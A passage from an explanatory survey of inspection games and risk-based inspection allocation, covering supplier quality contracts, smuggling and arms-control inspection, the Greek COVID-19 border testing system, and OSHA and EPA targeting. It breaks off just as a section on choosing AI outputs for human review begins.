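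The exact fractions are less reliable than the direction in which they move. An indifferent side has no reason of its own to keep to the equilibrium mix, and small departures can have large effects. If the buyer checked 60 percent of items instead of 67, low effort would cost the supplier 2.4 and high effort 2.6, so a supplier who noticed would use low effort every time. The game also requires the supplier to know roughly how often the buyer checks and to be able to adjust its effort, which is realistic for a maker of machine parts but less obviously so for an AI vendor.

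### What a larger rebate does

Raising the rebate to 40 lowers the share of items checked to 1/3. The average defect probability falls to 5/70 (0.071), which means the supplier uses low effort on 1/7 (0.14) of the items. The table also shows a smaller and a larger rebate.

| Rebate | Items checked | Low effort | Average p | Escapes per 100 items | Supplier's cost | Buyer's cost | Joint cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
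| 10 | All | Always | 0.20 | 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 20 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.10 | 3.3 | 2.67 | 3.00 | 5.67 |
| 40 | 1/3 | 1/7 | 0.071 | 4.8 | 2.67 | 2.14 | 4.81 |
| 80 | All | Never | 0.05 | 0 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 7.00 |

When the rebate rises from 20 to 40, the supplier delivers fewer defects, but more of them reach the buyer's customers because the buyer checks half as many items. The buyer would not see this effect by looking only at the quality of incoming parts.

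A rebate of 10 is too small to make high effort worthwhile for the supplier, even if the buyer checks every item. A rebate of 80 is large enough that checking pays for itself at a defect probability of 0.05, so the buyer checks every item. The supplier then always uses high effort, but the joint cost is the highest in the table because each check costs 5, while the rebate only moves money between the firms.

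The result depends on whether the buyer receives the supplier's payment. If the supplier paid the 20 as a fine to a third party, the buyer would still have to check two-thirds of the items to keep the supplier indifferent, but would break even at p = 5/30, or 0.167. Doubling the fine would halve the number of checks and leave p at 0.167. In the game with rebates, all of the improvement in p from 0.10 to 0.071 comes from the buyer's stronger incentive to check.

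Starbird (2001), in *Penalties, rewards, and inspection*, studied a supplier who chooses a batch size and a target quality to minimise its own expected cost. The penalty or reward needed to make the supplier meet the buyer's target depends on how the buyer inspects. In the simplified game, a rebate of just over 13.3 makes high effort worthwhile if the supplier is sure the buyer will check every item. If the buyer checks one item in three, the rebate has to be three times as large.

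### What the two firms would do together

If the two firms minimised their joint cost, the rebate would cancel out. Adding the costs in each cell of the first table gives 7 for high effort with checking, 3.5 for high effort without it, 5 for low effort with checking and 6 for low effort without it. The best plan is therefore high effort without checking, which has a joint cost of 3.5 per item, compared with 5.67 at the equilibrium with a rebate of 20.

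This plan would cut the supplier's cost from 2.67 to 2 and the buyer's from 3 to 1.5. But agreeing to it is not enough, because a supplier who expects no checks can save 2 by switching to low effort, which costs the buyer an extra 4.5.

A suitable contract can remove that temptation. Suppose the supplier pays 20 for every defective item, whether the buyer finds it in a check or a customer finds it later. Low effort now adds 0.15 × 20 = 3 to the supplier's payments and saves only 2, so the supplier chooses high effort however often the buyer checks. An escape costs the buyer only 10 after compensation, so the buyer does not check. The joint cost is 3.5, of which the supplier bears 3 and the buyer 0.5. The supplier pays slightly more than in the original equilibrium, but a small increase in the price of the parts would leave both firms better off. Reyniers and Tapiero were looking for contract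 conditions of this kind. The buyer must be able to trace a failure to the supplier, which is easier for a cracked casting than for a fault that several suppliers could have caused.

A warranty works less well for a supplier who cannot improve. In *Producer-Supplier Contracts with Incomplete Information*, Lim (2001) considered a buyer who does not know the supplier's quality and can offer either a rebate after inspection or a warranty. When the two firms have to share the cost of damage, the best contract is more likely to involve inspection if the supplier's quality is low, and a warranty if it is high. The simplified game gives a similar result. If the supplier's defect probability is fixed at 0.20, a check costs 5 and prevents an expected loss of 6. At 0.05, the check prevents an expected loss of only 1.5, so paying for the occasional failure is cheaper.

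### Competition, collaboration and all-or-none inspection

Tapiero and Kogan (2007), in *Risk and quality control in a supply chain*, compared the two situations for one supplier and one manufacturer. The game may have an interior solution when each firm looks after its own interests, but when they collaborate, one or both should inspect everything or nothing.

The simplified game shows where the difference comes from. For a given level of effort, the joint cost is

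effort cost + p × L + x × (c − p × L).

This is a straight line in x, so the minimum is at x = 0 or x = 1, as in Deming's rule. With high effort, p × L is 1.5, which is less than the cost of a check, so the firms should check nothing. With low effort, p × L is 6, so they should check everything. If high effort cost 4 instead of 2, the cheapest joint plan would be low effort and full inspection.

Each firm's cost is also a straight line in its own choice, but in the competitive game the slope of the buyer's line depends on the supplier's effort, and the slope of the supplier's line depends on how much the buyer checks. When neither firm can stay at an extreme without giving the other a reason to change its choice, both lines must be flat, which happens only when both firms choose intermediate levels. This interdependence doesn't arise in Deming's model because the supplier's p is fixed.

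Tapiero and Kogan call the collaborative result trivial and impractical. One practical difficulty is that a buyer who never inspects cannot tell whether the supplier is still using high effort. Companies that work closely together still sample each other's goods, which an all-or-none rule does not explain.

### Adding limits on statistical risk

Tapiero had already modelled sampling by both firms in *Acceptance sampling in a producer—supplier conflicting environment* (1995). In that model, the contract is already signed, and each firm decides how to sample the same lot. Both are risk neutral, meaning they care only about average costs. The supplier gains most from testing a lot before shipping it if the buyer is likely to test it on arrival and claim a penalty. The buyer gains most from testing if the supplier has not done so. The incentives are therefore circular, as they are with effort.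 Tapiero concluded that traditional sampling plans are limited because they leave out the firms' motives and the cost of information.

In 2001 Tapiero let the supplier choose both a sampling policy and the production yield, which is the share of output free of defects. With the contract terms fixed, this game has two equilibria. Only one remains once the supplier also chooses its best yield.

The later models again use the two risks of classical sampling. The type I risk, or producer's risk, is the chance of rejecting a good lot, and the type II risk, or consumer's risk, is the chance of accepting a bad one. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson built their theory of statistical testing on limits to these risks. Tapiero (2006), in *Strategic quality assurance*, used such limits in games between a buyer and a supplier who may have a motive to break the contract, and Tapiero (2007), in *Consumers risk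 and quality control in a collaborative supply chain*, applied them to firms that cooperate. In Tapiero and Kogan's model, the two firms minimise their expected costs without exceeding either limit. There can then be many possible equilibria, but Tapiero and Kogan found a practical solution for the collaborative case in which the firms sample part of the output.

A lot of 1,000 items from the simplified game shows how a limit on risk leads to partial sampling. Suppose the firms want less than a 10 percent chance of rejecting a good lot, made with high effort, and less than a 10 percent chance of accepting a bad lot, made with low effort. The smallest single sample that meets both limits is 32 items, with the buyer accepting the lot if no more than three are defective. This plan rejects 7 percent of good lots and accepts 9 percent of bad ones. The tests cost 160 per lot, compared with 5,000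 for checking every item.

The sample can also discourage low effort. Switching from high to low effort saves the supplier 2,000 per lot but raises the chance of rejection from 7 to 91 percent. If a rejected lot costs the supplier more than about 2,400, the supplier does better with high effort. Every lot is then good, and by Mood's result the buyer learns nothing from a sample about the rest of the lot. The buyer is paying for the test only because the supplier's expectation of it keeps effort high, so the buyer will be tempted to skip it.

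Work on these limits continued after 2007. *Transshipments in hazardous environments*, by Kogan and Sherill-Rofe, combines them with the effect of quality on demand, the subject Lee and Tapiero started with. In their model, products pass through several firms during transport and may suffer from extreme temperatures. The paper compares the inspection policies of competing firms with those of a single central planner.

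### Spreading a few inspections over many occasions

The buyer in the simplified game can check as many items as it likes. An inspector with a fixed number of inspections must also decide when to use them, a problem game theorists had studied well before Tapiero. Dresher (1962) wrote about it for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. In Dresher's problem, the inspector can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons from an assembly line or tremors that could be nuclear tests, and the other side can arrange its violations to avoid detection. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, in their survey *Inspection Games*, trace the whole field to such arms control problems in the 1960s.

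In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis describe a game between a customs inspector and a smuggler. The smuggler knows how many inspections are left and sees each one as it happens. Suppose there are two days, one inspection, and at most one smuggling attempt. The smuggler gains 1 by succeeding and loses 1 if caught. If the inspector uses the inspection on the first day, the smuggler can act on the second without risk. Saving it protects the second day but leaves the first uninspected.

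In the solution, the inspector inspects on the first day with probability 1/3, and the smuggler acts on the first day with the same probability. A smuggler who acts on the first day succeeds with probability 2/3 and fails with probability 1/3, for an average gain of 1/3. A smuggler who waits gains 1 if the inspector has already used the inspection and otherwise does nothing, so the average gain is also 1/3.

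Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a formula for any number of days n and inspections m. With the same payoffs, the smuggler's average gain is

C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)],

where C(n, m) is again the number of ways of choosing m days from n. For ten days, it gives these results:

| Inspections available | Chance of inspecting on the first day | Smuggler's average gain |
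|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.82 |
| 3 | 26% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 40% | 0.20 |
| 7 | 48% | 0.04 |

An inspector with seven inspections for ten days should have a 48 percent chance of inspecting on the first day, rather than 70 percent, because running out early leaves the remaining days unprotected. If getting caught ended the game but carried no penalty, every choice of seven days would be equally likely, and the chance would be 70 percent.

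Von Stengel also allowed the smuggler to try several times, with a different reward for each success, until the inspector catches one attempt. The best inspection plan does not depend on how many attempts the smuggler intends to make, provided the penalty for each attempt is proportional to its reward. This is useful because inspectors rarely learn what they missed on days they did not inspect.

### Announcing the policy

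In these games, each side chooses without knowing what the other will do, but an inspector may do better by announcing the probability of an inspection and sticking to it. Michael Maschler pointed this out in 1966. Avenhaus and colleagues consider such announcements a natural part of inspection games, since only the inspector can realistically announce a plan in advance.

In the two-day example, suppose an undetected violation costs the inspector 1 and a detected one costs 0.5, because the rules have still failed to prevent it. Without an announcement, the inspector still inspects on the first day with probability 1/3, the smuggler acts that day with probability 2/3, and the inspector's average loss is 0.67. If the inspector instead announces a probability slightly above 1/3, the smuggler does better to wait. A violation then happens only when the inspector has already used the inspection,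 and the average loss falls to about 0.33. The smuggler is no worse off than before. Von Stengel proved that an announcement has the same effect with more days and more inspections, so the smuggler obeys the rules for as long as the inspector has any inspections left.

Announcing the inspection rate can help the buyer in the simplified game too. If the rebate is 40 and the buyer announces that it will check slightly more than one item in three, the supplier always uses high effort. The defect probability then falls from 0.071 to 0.05, and the buyer's average cost falls from 2.14 to 2.00.

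With a rebate of 20, however, the buyer does not gain by deterring low effort. Announcing checks on slightly more than two-thirds of the items would raise its cost from 3.00 to 3.17. The buyer would do better to announce slightly less than two-thirds and collect the rebates while the supplier uses low effort every time, which would bring its cost to about 2.67. Von Stengel's result requires that the inspector prefer the other side to comply at the announced rate of inspection, but a buyer who makes enough money from the defects it catches may prefer low effort.

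The promise is hard to keep because once the supplier has switched to high effort, the buyer loses money by inspecting. With a rebate of 40, each check costs the buyer 5 and brings in an average of only 0.05 × 70 = 3.5. The buyer would rather skip it, and a supplier who suspects this will go back to low effort. Von Stengel therefore has the inspector decide when to inspect by using something like a roulette wheel, whose probabilities the other side can verify.

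### Why checking only the riskiest sources can backfire

When suppliers respond to inspection, a low defect probability p may be the result of earlier checks, and p can rise if a ranking moves those checks elsewhere.

Suppose that two suppliers, A and B, each send 100 items under the contract with a rebate of 20, and that the buyer has time for 134 checks. If the buyer announces 67 checks on each supplier, both use high effort, and the 66 unchecked items contain an average of 3.3 defects. If A's record then looks slightly worse, perhaps by chance, the buyer may decide to check all of A's items and only 34 of B's. A has no reason to change, but B now saves money by using low effort. B's 66 unchecked items contain an average of 13.2 defects, four times as many as before. B will then rank as the riskier supplier, and if the buyer shifts the extra checks to B, A will cut its effort.

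Deutsch, Golany and colleagues (2013), in *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds*, analysed a related problem in which one violator chooses among several sites. When the inspector cannot deter every violation, the equilibrium inspection plan gives the violator the same expected payoff at every inspected site. The inspector leaves a site uninspected only if a violation there would bring a lower payoff even without inspection.

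For example, a violator might gain 10, 6 or 2 by breaking the rules at three sites, and lose 20 if caught. The inspector can inspect one site 40 percent of the time, or divide that 40 percent between sites. Using it all on the first site would lower the violator's average gain there to 10 − 0.4 × 20 = 2, so the violator would move to the second site and gain 6. The equilibrium is to inspect the first site 30 percent of the time and the second 10 percent, which leaves an average gain of 4 at each. The third site needs no inspection, because the violator would gain only 2 there. To deter violations everywhere, the inspector would need to inspect the three sites 50, 30 and 10 percent of the time.

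Deutsch and colleagues also found that a larger budget can leave the inspector worse off. Suppose the inspector loses 10 from an undetected violation at any of these sites and nothing from a detected one. With a budget of 19 percent, the inspector spends it all on the first site, the violator still prefers that site, and the average loss is 8.1. With 21 percent, the first two sites become equally attractive, and the violator chooses each half the time. The inspector is almost never at the second site, so the average loss rises to 8.95. Even a budget of 40 percent lowers it only to 8.0.

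Inspectors can sometimes deter more people by concentrating their checks on one group than by spreading them. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) gives the example of a town with 100 citizens, half of whom would commit a crime unless they were certain of being caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose them at random, nobody is certain of being caught, and 50 people commit crimes. If the police instead announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes, who make up half the population, only the 25 potential criminals with blue eyes commit crimes, because they know they won't be checked.

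The same approach works for the buyer when checks are scarce. Suppose the buyer has many identical suppliers under the contract with a rebate of 20 and can check only half of all items. Checking half of each supplier's items deters none of them, because the threshold is two-thirds, and 10 percent of all items are escapes. If the buyer instead announces that it will check just over two-thirds of the items from slightly under three-quarters of the suppliers, and none from the rest, the escape rate falls to about 6 percent. The buyer's mistake with A and B was to check more of A's items than deterrence required, which used up checks that would have deterred B.

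The crackdown works only if suppliers know which group they are in and cannot switch. Eeckhout and colleagues tested their theory on speeding in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders, where the police announced in advance where and when they would use radar. The data covered 6.5 million cars from 2000 to 2003. By comparing drivers on announced and unannounced stretches of road, they estimated how much enforcement deterred speeding, and concluded that the value of the lives saved by slightly more enforcement would be close to its cost.

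Whether to concentrate inspection also depends on how the chance of detection grows with inspection time. Avenhaus and Kilgour (2003), in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, studied this problem for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They considered two countries and inspections that can miss a violation. If each extra hour of inspection adds less to the chance of detection than the one before, as on Koopman's exponential curve, the inspector should divide the hours between the two countries. If each extra hour adds more, the inspector should pick one country at random and spend all the time there. Neither country knows in advance which one the inspector will pick, so both have a reason to comply.

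## Learning defect probabilities from inspection results, 1990s to 2021

In most inspection games, the inspector knows how the other side's choices affect the chance of a defect. But real inspectors usually have to estimate defect probabilities from their own results, which depend on what they chose to check. A buyer with one new supplier learns about the rest of a crate from every item checked. Choosing what to check is harder with several suppliers, because a buyer who checks one supplier's items learns nothing about another's.

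### Catching defects and learning about them

Suppose a buyer has time to check 1,000 items and receives far more than that from each of two suppliers. Supplier A has a long record, with 10 percent of its items defective. Supplier B is new. From experience with similar firms, the buyer thinks there is a one-in-four chance that B's defect probability is 0.30 and a three-in-four chance that it is 0.02, for an average of 0.09. All checks cost the same and never miss a defect, and every defective item that goes unchecked does the same harm.

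A ranks first on the current estimates, so the buyer uses all 1,000 checks on A and finds 100 defects on average. The estimate for B stays at 0.09 because the buyer never checks B.

The buyer could instead start with 20 trial checks on B. These find 1.8 defects on average, compared with 2.0 from the same number of checks on A. If at least three of the 20 items are defective, B is probably the bad kind, and the buyer makes the other 980 checks there. Otherwise the buyer goes back to A. This plan finds about 147 defects on average, close to the 150 that a buyer who knew B's quality from the start would find.

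The trial is worthwhile because so many checks follow it. With only 25 checks in total, the same trial would leave five checks in which to use the result and would raise the average from 2.50 defects to 2.54.

An inspector can use a check to catch defects, which statisticians call *exploitation*, or to improve an estimate, which they call *exploration*. Choosing between them is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts.

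### Mistakes that ranking cannot correct

Inspectors see outcomes only for the items they inspect. This *selective observation* means that ranking by estimated risk corrects some mistakes and preserves others.

Checking the items that seem most likely to be defective tends to correct estimates that are too high, but estimates that are too low can last indefinitely. Suppose a reviewer believes that 10 percent of the items from one source are defective and 2 percent of those from another. If the second figure is really 15 percent, the reviewer will check only the first source, find defects in about 10 percent of its items, and see nothing wrong with the ranking. If the reviewer instead believed the second figure was 15 percent when it was really 2, they would check that source first and soon notice how rare its defects were.

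According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, when OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, targets inspections by injury rate alone, it visits many firms that fully comply with the rules. It also misses firms that report injuries inaccurately and firms whose hazards have not yet seriously hurt anyone.

The usual remedy is to check some low-ranked items at random. Suppose a reviewer checks the 100 highest-ranked items and a random 50 of the other 1,000, and finds 20 defects in the first group and two in the second. Each low-ranked item had a one-in-20 chance of being checked, so each defect found there represents about 20. The estimated total is 20 + 2 × 20 = 60 defects, two-thirds of them in the group that would go unchecked if the reviewer used only the ranking. This method, called inverse propensity weighting, gives only a rough estimate with so few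 checks, because a random 50 items from a group with a 4 percent defect rate contain no defects 13 percent of the time.

### A shipment of items with different values

A Bayesian model of shipments allows for both unknown defect probabilities and a supplier who may try to outguess the buyer. The buyer knows the monetary value v_i of each of the N items in a shipment, but not θ_i, the probability that the item fails to meet its specification. The buyer cannot check every item and wants to minimise the expected total value of the nonconforming items it misses.

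In a Bayesian treatment, the buyer describes what it knows about each θ_i with a probability distribution and revises this as results arrive. Let m_i be the current mean of θ_i, and let x_i be the probability that the buyer checks item i. If checks are perfect, the expected undetected value is the sum over all items of

(1 − x_i) × v_i × m_i.

If every check costs the same, this sum is smallest when the buyer always checks the items with the highest v_i × m_i. But a supplier who can work out which items will be checked can put the nonconforming ones elsewhere. The buyer therefore has to select items at random, although each item's chance of selection can still depend on its value and risk.

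For example, a shipment might contain 10 items worth 1,000 each and 90 worth 100 each, all with a mean defect probability of 5 percent, and the buyer might have time for 10 checks. If the buyer checks the 10 valuable items, the expected value of undetected defective items is 450. If the buyer instead selects each item independently, with a probability proportional to its value, a valuable item has a 53 percent chance of being checked and a cheap one has a 5.3 percent chance. The buyer still makes 10 checks on average, but the expected undetected value rises to 663.

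The extra 213 results from choosing items at random, which keeps the supplier from predicting which ones the buyer will open. A supplier who knew that the buyer would open only the valuable items could make all 90 cheap ones defective and pass off 9,000 worth of bad goods. Under random selection, the buyer opens at least one cheap item more than 99 percent of the time and would discover the defects. The random checks also improve the buyer's estimates of the defect probability. If the cheap items share one unknown defect probability and the buyer starts with a Beta(1, 19) prior, finding one defect in five inspected cheap items raises the mean from 5 to 8 percent.

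### Processes that fail between inspections

A machine can work properly for weeks, fail, and then produce defects until someone notices, so the inspector's estimate goes out of date between inspections. *Stochastic allocation of inspection capacity to competitive processes* (2002) models several such processes that fail randomly and independently and share a limited inspection capacity. Inspections reveal only part of a process's state. Like Yao and Zheng's model of batch production, this is a Markov decision process. The manager minimises the expected cost over an unlimited future, with later costs counting for less.

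The best policy uses thresholds, but a much simpler rule, always inspecting the machine most likely to have failed, shows why the chance of failure can guide the choice. Suppose machine A fails with probability 1 percent per hour and machine B with probability 4 percent, their failures do equal harm, and an inspector can examine one machine each hour and repair it if necessary. B has a 4 percent chance of failure an hour after its last inspection. A's chance is 3.9 percent after four hours and 4.9 percent after five, so the inspector examines B four times, then A once, and repeats the cycle. A machine's chance of failure rises until it is inspected, so the rule doesn't neglect any machine for long unless its assumed failure rate is far too low.

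Finding the exact policy takes a lot of computing because the manager has to consider every combination of states. Six machines with 20 possible states each have 64 million combinations. The 2002 paper also offers an approximation that breaks the problem into parts. In numerical experiments, the approximation took far less time and still produced very good policies.

Chip factories face this problem at many points along a production line. Hall and colleagues at the manufacturer ON Semiconductor derived a simple formula for dividing inspections between the layers of a chip, in *A Quality-Cost Model of In-line inspections for excursion detection and reduction*. An excursion is a burst of defects that continues until someone finds the cause. Suppose layer i has h_i excursions a week, each costs C_i for every week it continues, and inspectors examine the layer n_i times a week with detection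 probability d_i. An excursion starts on average halfway between two inspections, and finding it takes 1/d_i inspections on average. The expected cost is then roughly

½ × a_i / n_i, where a_i = h_i × C_i / d_i.

One more inspection of layer i lowers this cost by about ½ × a_i / n_i². The total is lowest when this saving is the same for every layer, which makes n_i proportional to the square root of a_i. If three layers have a_i values of 1, 4 and 25 and the factory can make 80 inspections, it should make 10, 20 and 50. The total expected cost is then 0.40, compared with 0.56 if the inspections are divided either equally or in proportion to a_i.

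In this formula, a poor check is a reason to inspect more often, whereas a low d in the review value, p × d × L / c, is a reason to check something else. They differ because the next inspection can still find an excursion that the last one missed, and the excursion does more damage in the meantime.

The factory has to learn the values of h_i. Hall and colleagues start with the same number of inspections for each layer and shift them towards the riskier layers as data accumulate. For a layer with few or no recorded excursions, they suggest using the lower confidence limit for the average time between excursions. At the 95 percent level, a layer with no excursions in 300 days would be treated as having one every 100 days, so a short clean record does not remove it from the plan. They report using the model successfully on a high-volume production line, but give no figure for the savings.

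A factory can choose which batches to inspect as production proceeds, instead of fixing a rule such as "every tenth batch" in advance. If one machine has processed 60 batches since its last inspection and another has processed five, inspecting the newest batch from the first machine provides evidence about many more products. Rodriguez-Verjan, Dauzère-Pérès and Pinaton studied how to divide inspection capacity under this kind of sampling in *Optimized allocation of defect inspection capacity with a dynamic sampling strategy*. Bettayeb, Bassetto and Sahnoun (2014) allocated limited inspection capacity according to the losses at risk in *Quality control planning to prevent excessive scrap production*. They used a model to calculate that their plan would cut potential losses to a third in a simplified case from a chip factory.

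### Scarce COVID-19 tests at the Greek border

Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020 with far too few COVID-19 tests to check everyone who arrived. From August to the end of October, it used a system called Eva to select travellers for testing at 40 airports, seaports and land crossings. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues describe the system's design and results in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*. In August and September, about 41,800 households arrived each day, and border staff tested about 17 percent of them. About two in 1,000 travellers were infected.

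Each household filled in a form at least a day before arrival, giving country, region, age group and gender. The team didn't ask for occupation, which might have helped predict infection, because it seemed too invasive. The system sorted travellers into types and used the past 14 days of results to estimate the prevalence of infection in each. In practice the types depended only on country and region. Age and gender never improved the predictions, probably because one person filled in the form for the whole household.

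Infections were so rare that the share of positive tests was a very poor estimate of prevalence. On 1 September, assuming zero prevalence for every country would have been more accurate on average. The system therefore combined each type's results with those of similar countries. Suppose similar countries suggest a prevalence of 0.2 percent, and this figure is given the same weight as one positive in 500 tests. A country with one positive in 100 tests then gets an estimate of (1 + 1) / (500 + 100), or 0.33 percent, instead of 1 percent. As a country's own tests accumulate, they outweigh the figure from similar countries.

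The system ranked types by an index that increased with both estimated prevalence and the uncertainty of the estimate. If it had tested only the types with the highest estimates, it would soon have had no recent data on the others. A companion paper, *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, explains that a sudden rise in one of those types could then have gone unnoticed.

The index, g, is the prevalence at which a tester would be indifferent between this type and an alternative with a known prevalence of g. It rests on the optimistic assumption that one test will reveal the type's true prevalence, θ, after which the tester can stay with whichever is higher. If each later test counts γ times as much as the one before, then

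g = (1 − γ) × m + γ × E[max(θ, g)],

where m is the current estimate and E is the average over the uncertainty about θ. For a type with a known prevalence of 0.3 percent, g is simply 0.3 percent. Another type might have a three-in-four chance of 0.1 percent and a one-in-four chance of 0.5 percent. Its average is only 0.2 percent, but with γ at 0.9 its index is 0.41 percent, so it comes first.

Laboratories took up to two days to return results, so without an adjustment the top-ranked type would have kept receiving tests all day. After assigning each test, the system therefore updated that type as if an average result had already come back, adding m to the count of positives and 1 − m to the count of negatives. This left the estimate unchanged but reduced its uncertainty, so the type's index fell and another type eventually ranked first. When several entry points had travellers of the chosen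 type, the system used the one with the most tests left, to save tests at the smaller ones for rarer types.

The team also adjusted the system so that every type with enough arrivals received at least 500 tests every 14 days. They describe this as roughly enough to tell a prevalence of 0.5 percent from one of 0.1 percent. The distinction is still rough, since 500 tests find an average of 2.5 infections at the higher prevalence and 0.5 at the lower. Flagging types with two or more positives would miss 29 percent of those at the higher prevalence and wrongly flag 9 percent of those at the lower.

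### How much the Greek system gained

Bastani and colleagues estimate that in August and September Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. The ratio fell to 1.36 in October because fewer people arrived, so staff could test a larger share of them and choosing whom to test mattered less.

The team counted the infections that Eva found in actual use and used inverse propensity weighting to estimate how many random testing would have found. For instance, if border staff tested 30 percent of one type of traveler and found 12 infections, testing 10 percent would have found about four. This method is more reliable than a simulation that relies on guesses about test results for types nobody tested.

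Policies that use public data are a stronger benchmark. In the peak season, Eva found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections as testing travellers in proportion to their country's reported cases, deaths or share of positive tests would have found. In October it found only 9 to 14 percent more. Public data predicted infection among travellers very poorly. Four models based on them were barely better than chance at telling high-risk countries from low-risk ones, and countries' reported cases typically lagged behind the border results by nine days.

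None of these comparisons isolates the value of the exploratory tests, which would require comparing Eva with a version that always tested the types with the highest estimates. Officials also used the estimates as early warnings, to decide which countries' travellers should have to show a negative test before departure. The team estimates that this kept out additional infected travellers, equal to 6.7 percent of the number Eva caught in the peak season.

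### What random inspections revealed about workplace safety

OSHA's random inspections came from a programme called Site-Specific Targeting, which ran from 1999 to 2014. Each year the agency listed about 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates and a second group of about 7,000 with the next highest. If a local office could not inspect its whole list, software picked workplaces from it at random. Johnson and colleagues (2023, online appendix) used the lists from 2001 to 2010 to compare workplaces that OSHA had picked with similar ones it had not.

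Because of this randomness, Johnson and colleagues could estimate how many injuries an inspection prevents at different kinds of workplace, which cannot be learned from ordinary inspection records. They repeatedly split the sample in half, trained machine-learning models on one half, and used the other to test whether inspections had prevented more injuries where the models predicted they would.

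They then estimated how many injuries OSHA would have averted with the same number of inspections under three other rules. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the results. Inspecting the workplaces with the most injuries over the previous four years would have averted 1.9 times as many injuries as the actual programme. The figure was 2.1 times for choosing those with the most predicted injuries, and 2.2 times for choosing those where the models predicted inspections would help most.

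Most of the gain therefore came from using a longer record, which needs no machine learning and is easy to explain. The actual programme relied on injury rates from a single year, which fluctuate a lot. For example, if 1,000 ordinary workplaces average two injuries a year, 50 dangerous ones average six, and injuries occur at random, a list of workplaces with at least six injuries in one year would contain about 17 ordinary and 28 dangerous ones. A list of those with at least 16 injuries in four years would contain about eight ordinary and 48 dangerous ones.

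The gains are estimates because OSHA never used these rules, but they are based on randomised inspections, which are much better evidence than ordinary records. The estimated gains were similar when the models used only data OSHA would have had at the time. Johnson and colleagues estimated that the rules could have prevented up to 16,000 injuries over the decade.

The size of the underlying effect is less certain. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, uses the researchers' pre-specified analysis. It found that each inspection prevented 0.8 serious injuries, a 4 percent drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The later figure of 2.4 injuries, or 9 percent, covers a longer period. The lower figure is conservative because it does not adjust for the 24 percent of comparison workplaces that OSHA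 inspected within the next three years. Even so, doubling an effect of 0.8 injuries would prevent far fewer injuries than doubling one of 2.4.

### Water pollution and hazardous waste

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and state governments regulate more than 300,000 facilities under the Clean Water Act and inspect fewer than 10 percent of them each year. Miyuki Hino, Elinor Benami and Nina Brooks of Stanford University used past inspections to predict each facility's chance of failing one from its location, industry and history. According to Stanford News' *Stanford students deploy machine learning to aid environmental monitoring* (2018), they simulated four ways of assigning inspections using these predictions. With the fewest constraints, inspectors would find up to seven times as many violations as under existing practice. With more realistic constraints, including a minimum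 chance of inspection for every facility and a separate budget for each state, they would find about twice as many.

The higher figure is less reliable because it depends most on predictions for facilities that inspectors had rarely or never visited. Inspectors may have chosen past visits for reasons missing from the data, such as a complaint or a strange smell. If 20 percent of the facilities they visited failed, but only 5 percent of similar-looking unvisited ones would have, a model trained on the visits would predict 20 percent for both. Much of this problem is absent from the US workplace data because software chose those inspections at random.

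Researchers at the University of Chicago built a model to choose inspections for hazardous waste. Its predicted hit rate was well above the EPA's historical one, but the regulators were not convinced, so the researchers and the agency ran a field trial comparing the model's choices with the agency's usual ones. In early results, the model's choices led inspectors to 82 percent more serious violators at no extra cost, and the EPA decided to use the approach nationwide. The gain was smaller than most of the simulations predicted, but the trial is more direct evidence because inspectors actually found the violations.

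### Gaming and fairness

Facilities that know how inspectors choose may change what they report or relax their standards when they expect no visit. The Stanford researchers recommend selecting some facilities at random, whatever their scores, and retraining the model from time to time. The random inspections would deter low-risk facilities from such behavior and provide data on them.

Johnson and colleagues looked for such behaviour in the OSHA programme and found none. A workplace just above the cutoff for one of the lists was about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected than one just below it. Reported injury rates did not cluster just under the cutoffs, as they would have if employers had been manipulating their reports. Among workplaces that OSHA did not inspect, those just above a cutoff had no fewer injuries afterwards than those just below, so the threat of inspection alone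 seemed to have no effect.

These results may not carry over to a more predictable rule. The cutoffs usually changed every year and depended on injuries from two years earlier, and OSHA did not tell workplaces they were on a list until an inspector arrived. A rule based on four years of records would be easier to anticipate. Conversable Economist suggests that predictability may not be bad for employers with persistently poor records, but that keeping some randomness could still be wise.

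Choices that seem technical can affect fairness. In *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance*, Benami, Whitaker and colleagues (2021) examined an EPA initiative to halve the rate of serious violations of the Clean Water Act. The initiative covered facilities with individual permits but not those with general permits. General permits, which each cover many similar facilities, made up more than half the total. States differ in which type of permit they give to the same kind of plant, and about 30 percent of facilities in each group were serious violators. Leaving out general permits shifted protection away from areas with larger minority populations.

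The initiative also counted every serious violator equally. Measured as a percentage over the limit, the total excess among facilities with individual permits that seriously exceeded their nitrogen limits was very unevenly distributed: the half closest to their limits accounted for only 1.8 percent of it, and a single facility accounted for about 40 percent. Ranking facilities by the probability of a violation favored smaller ones in whiter, more rural areas, while ranking them by predicted excess favored the worst violators, which were in areas with larger minority populations. Taking the size of the harm into account here also helped the communities that the simpler ranking had neglected, whereas the most profitable ranking in the tax-audit study concentrated audits on people with lower incomes.

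## Ranking AI outputs for a fixed amount of human review, 2025 and 2026

AI systems can answer questions, summarise documents and write code much faster than people can read the results. Organisations that want human review therefore have to choose which outputs to check, much as the Greek border team had to choose which travellers to test. Several papers from 2026 study that choice. Some rank outputs only by the chance of an error, while others also account for how much harm the error would do or whether a reviewer could fix it.

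### What the terms mean for AI outputs

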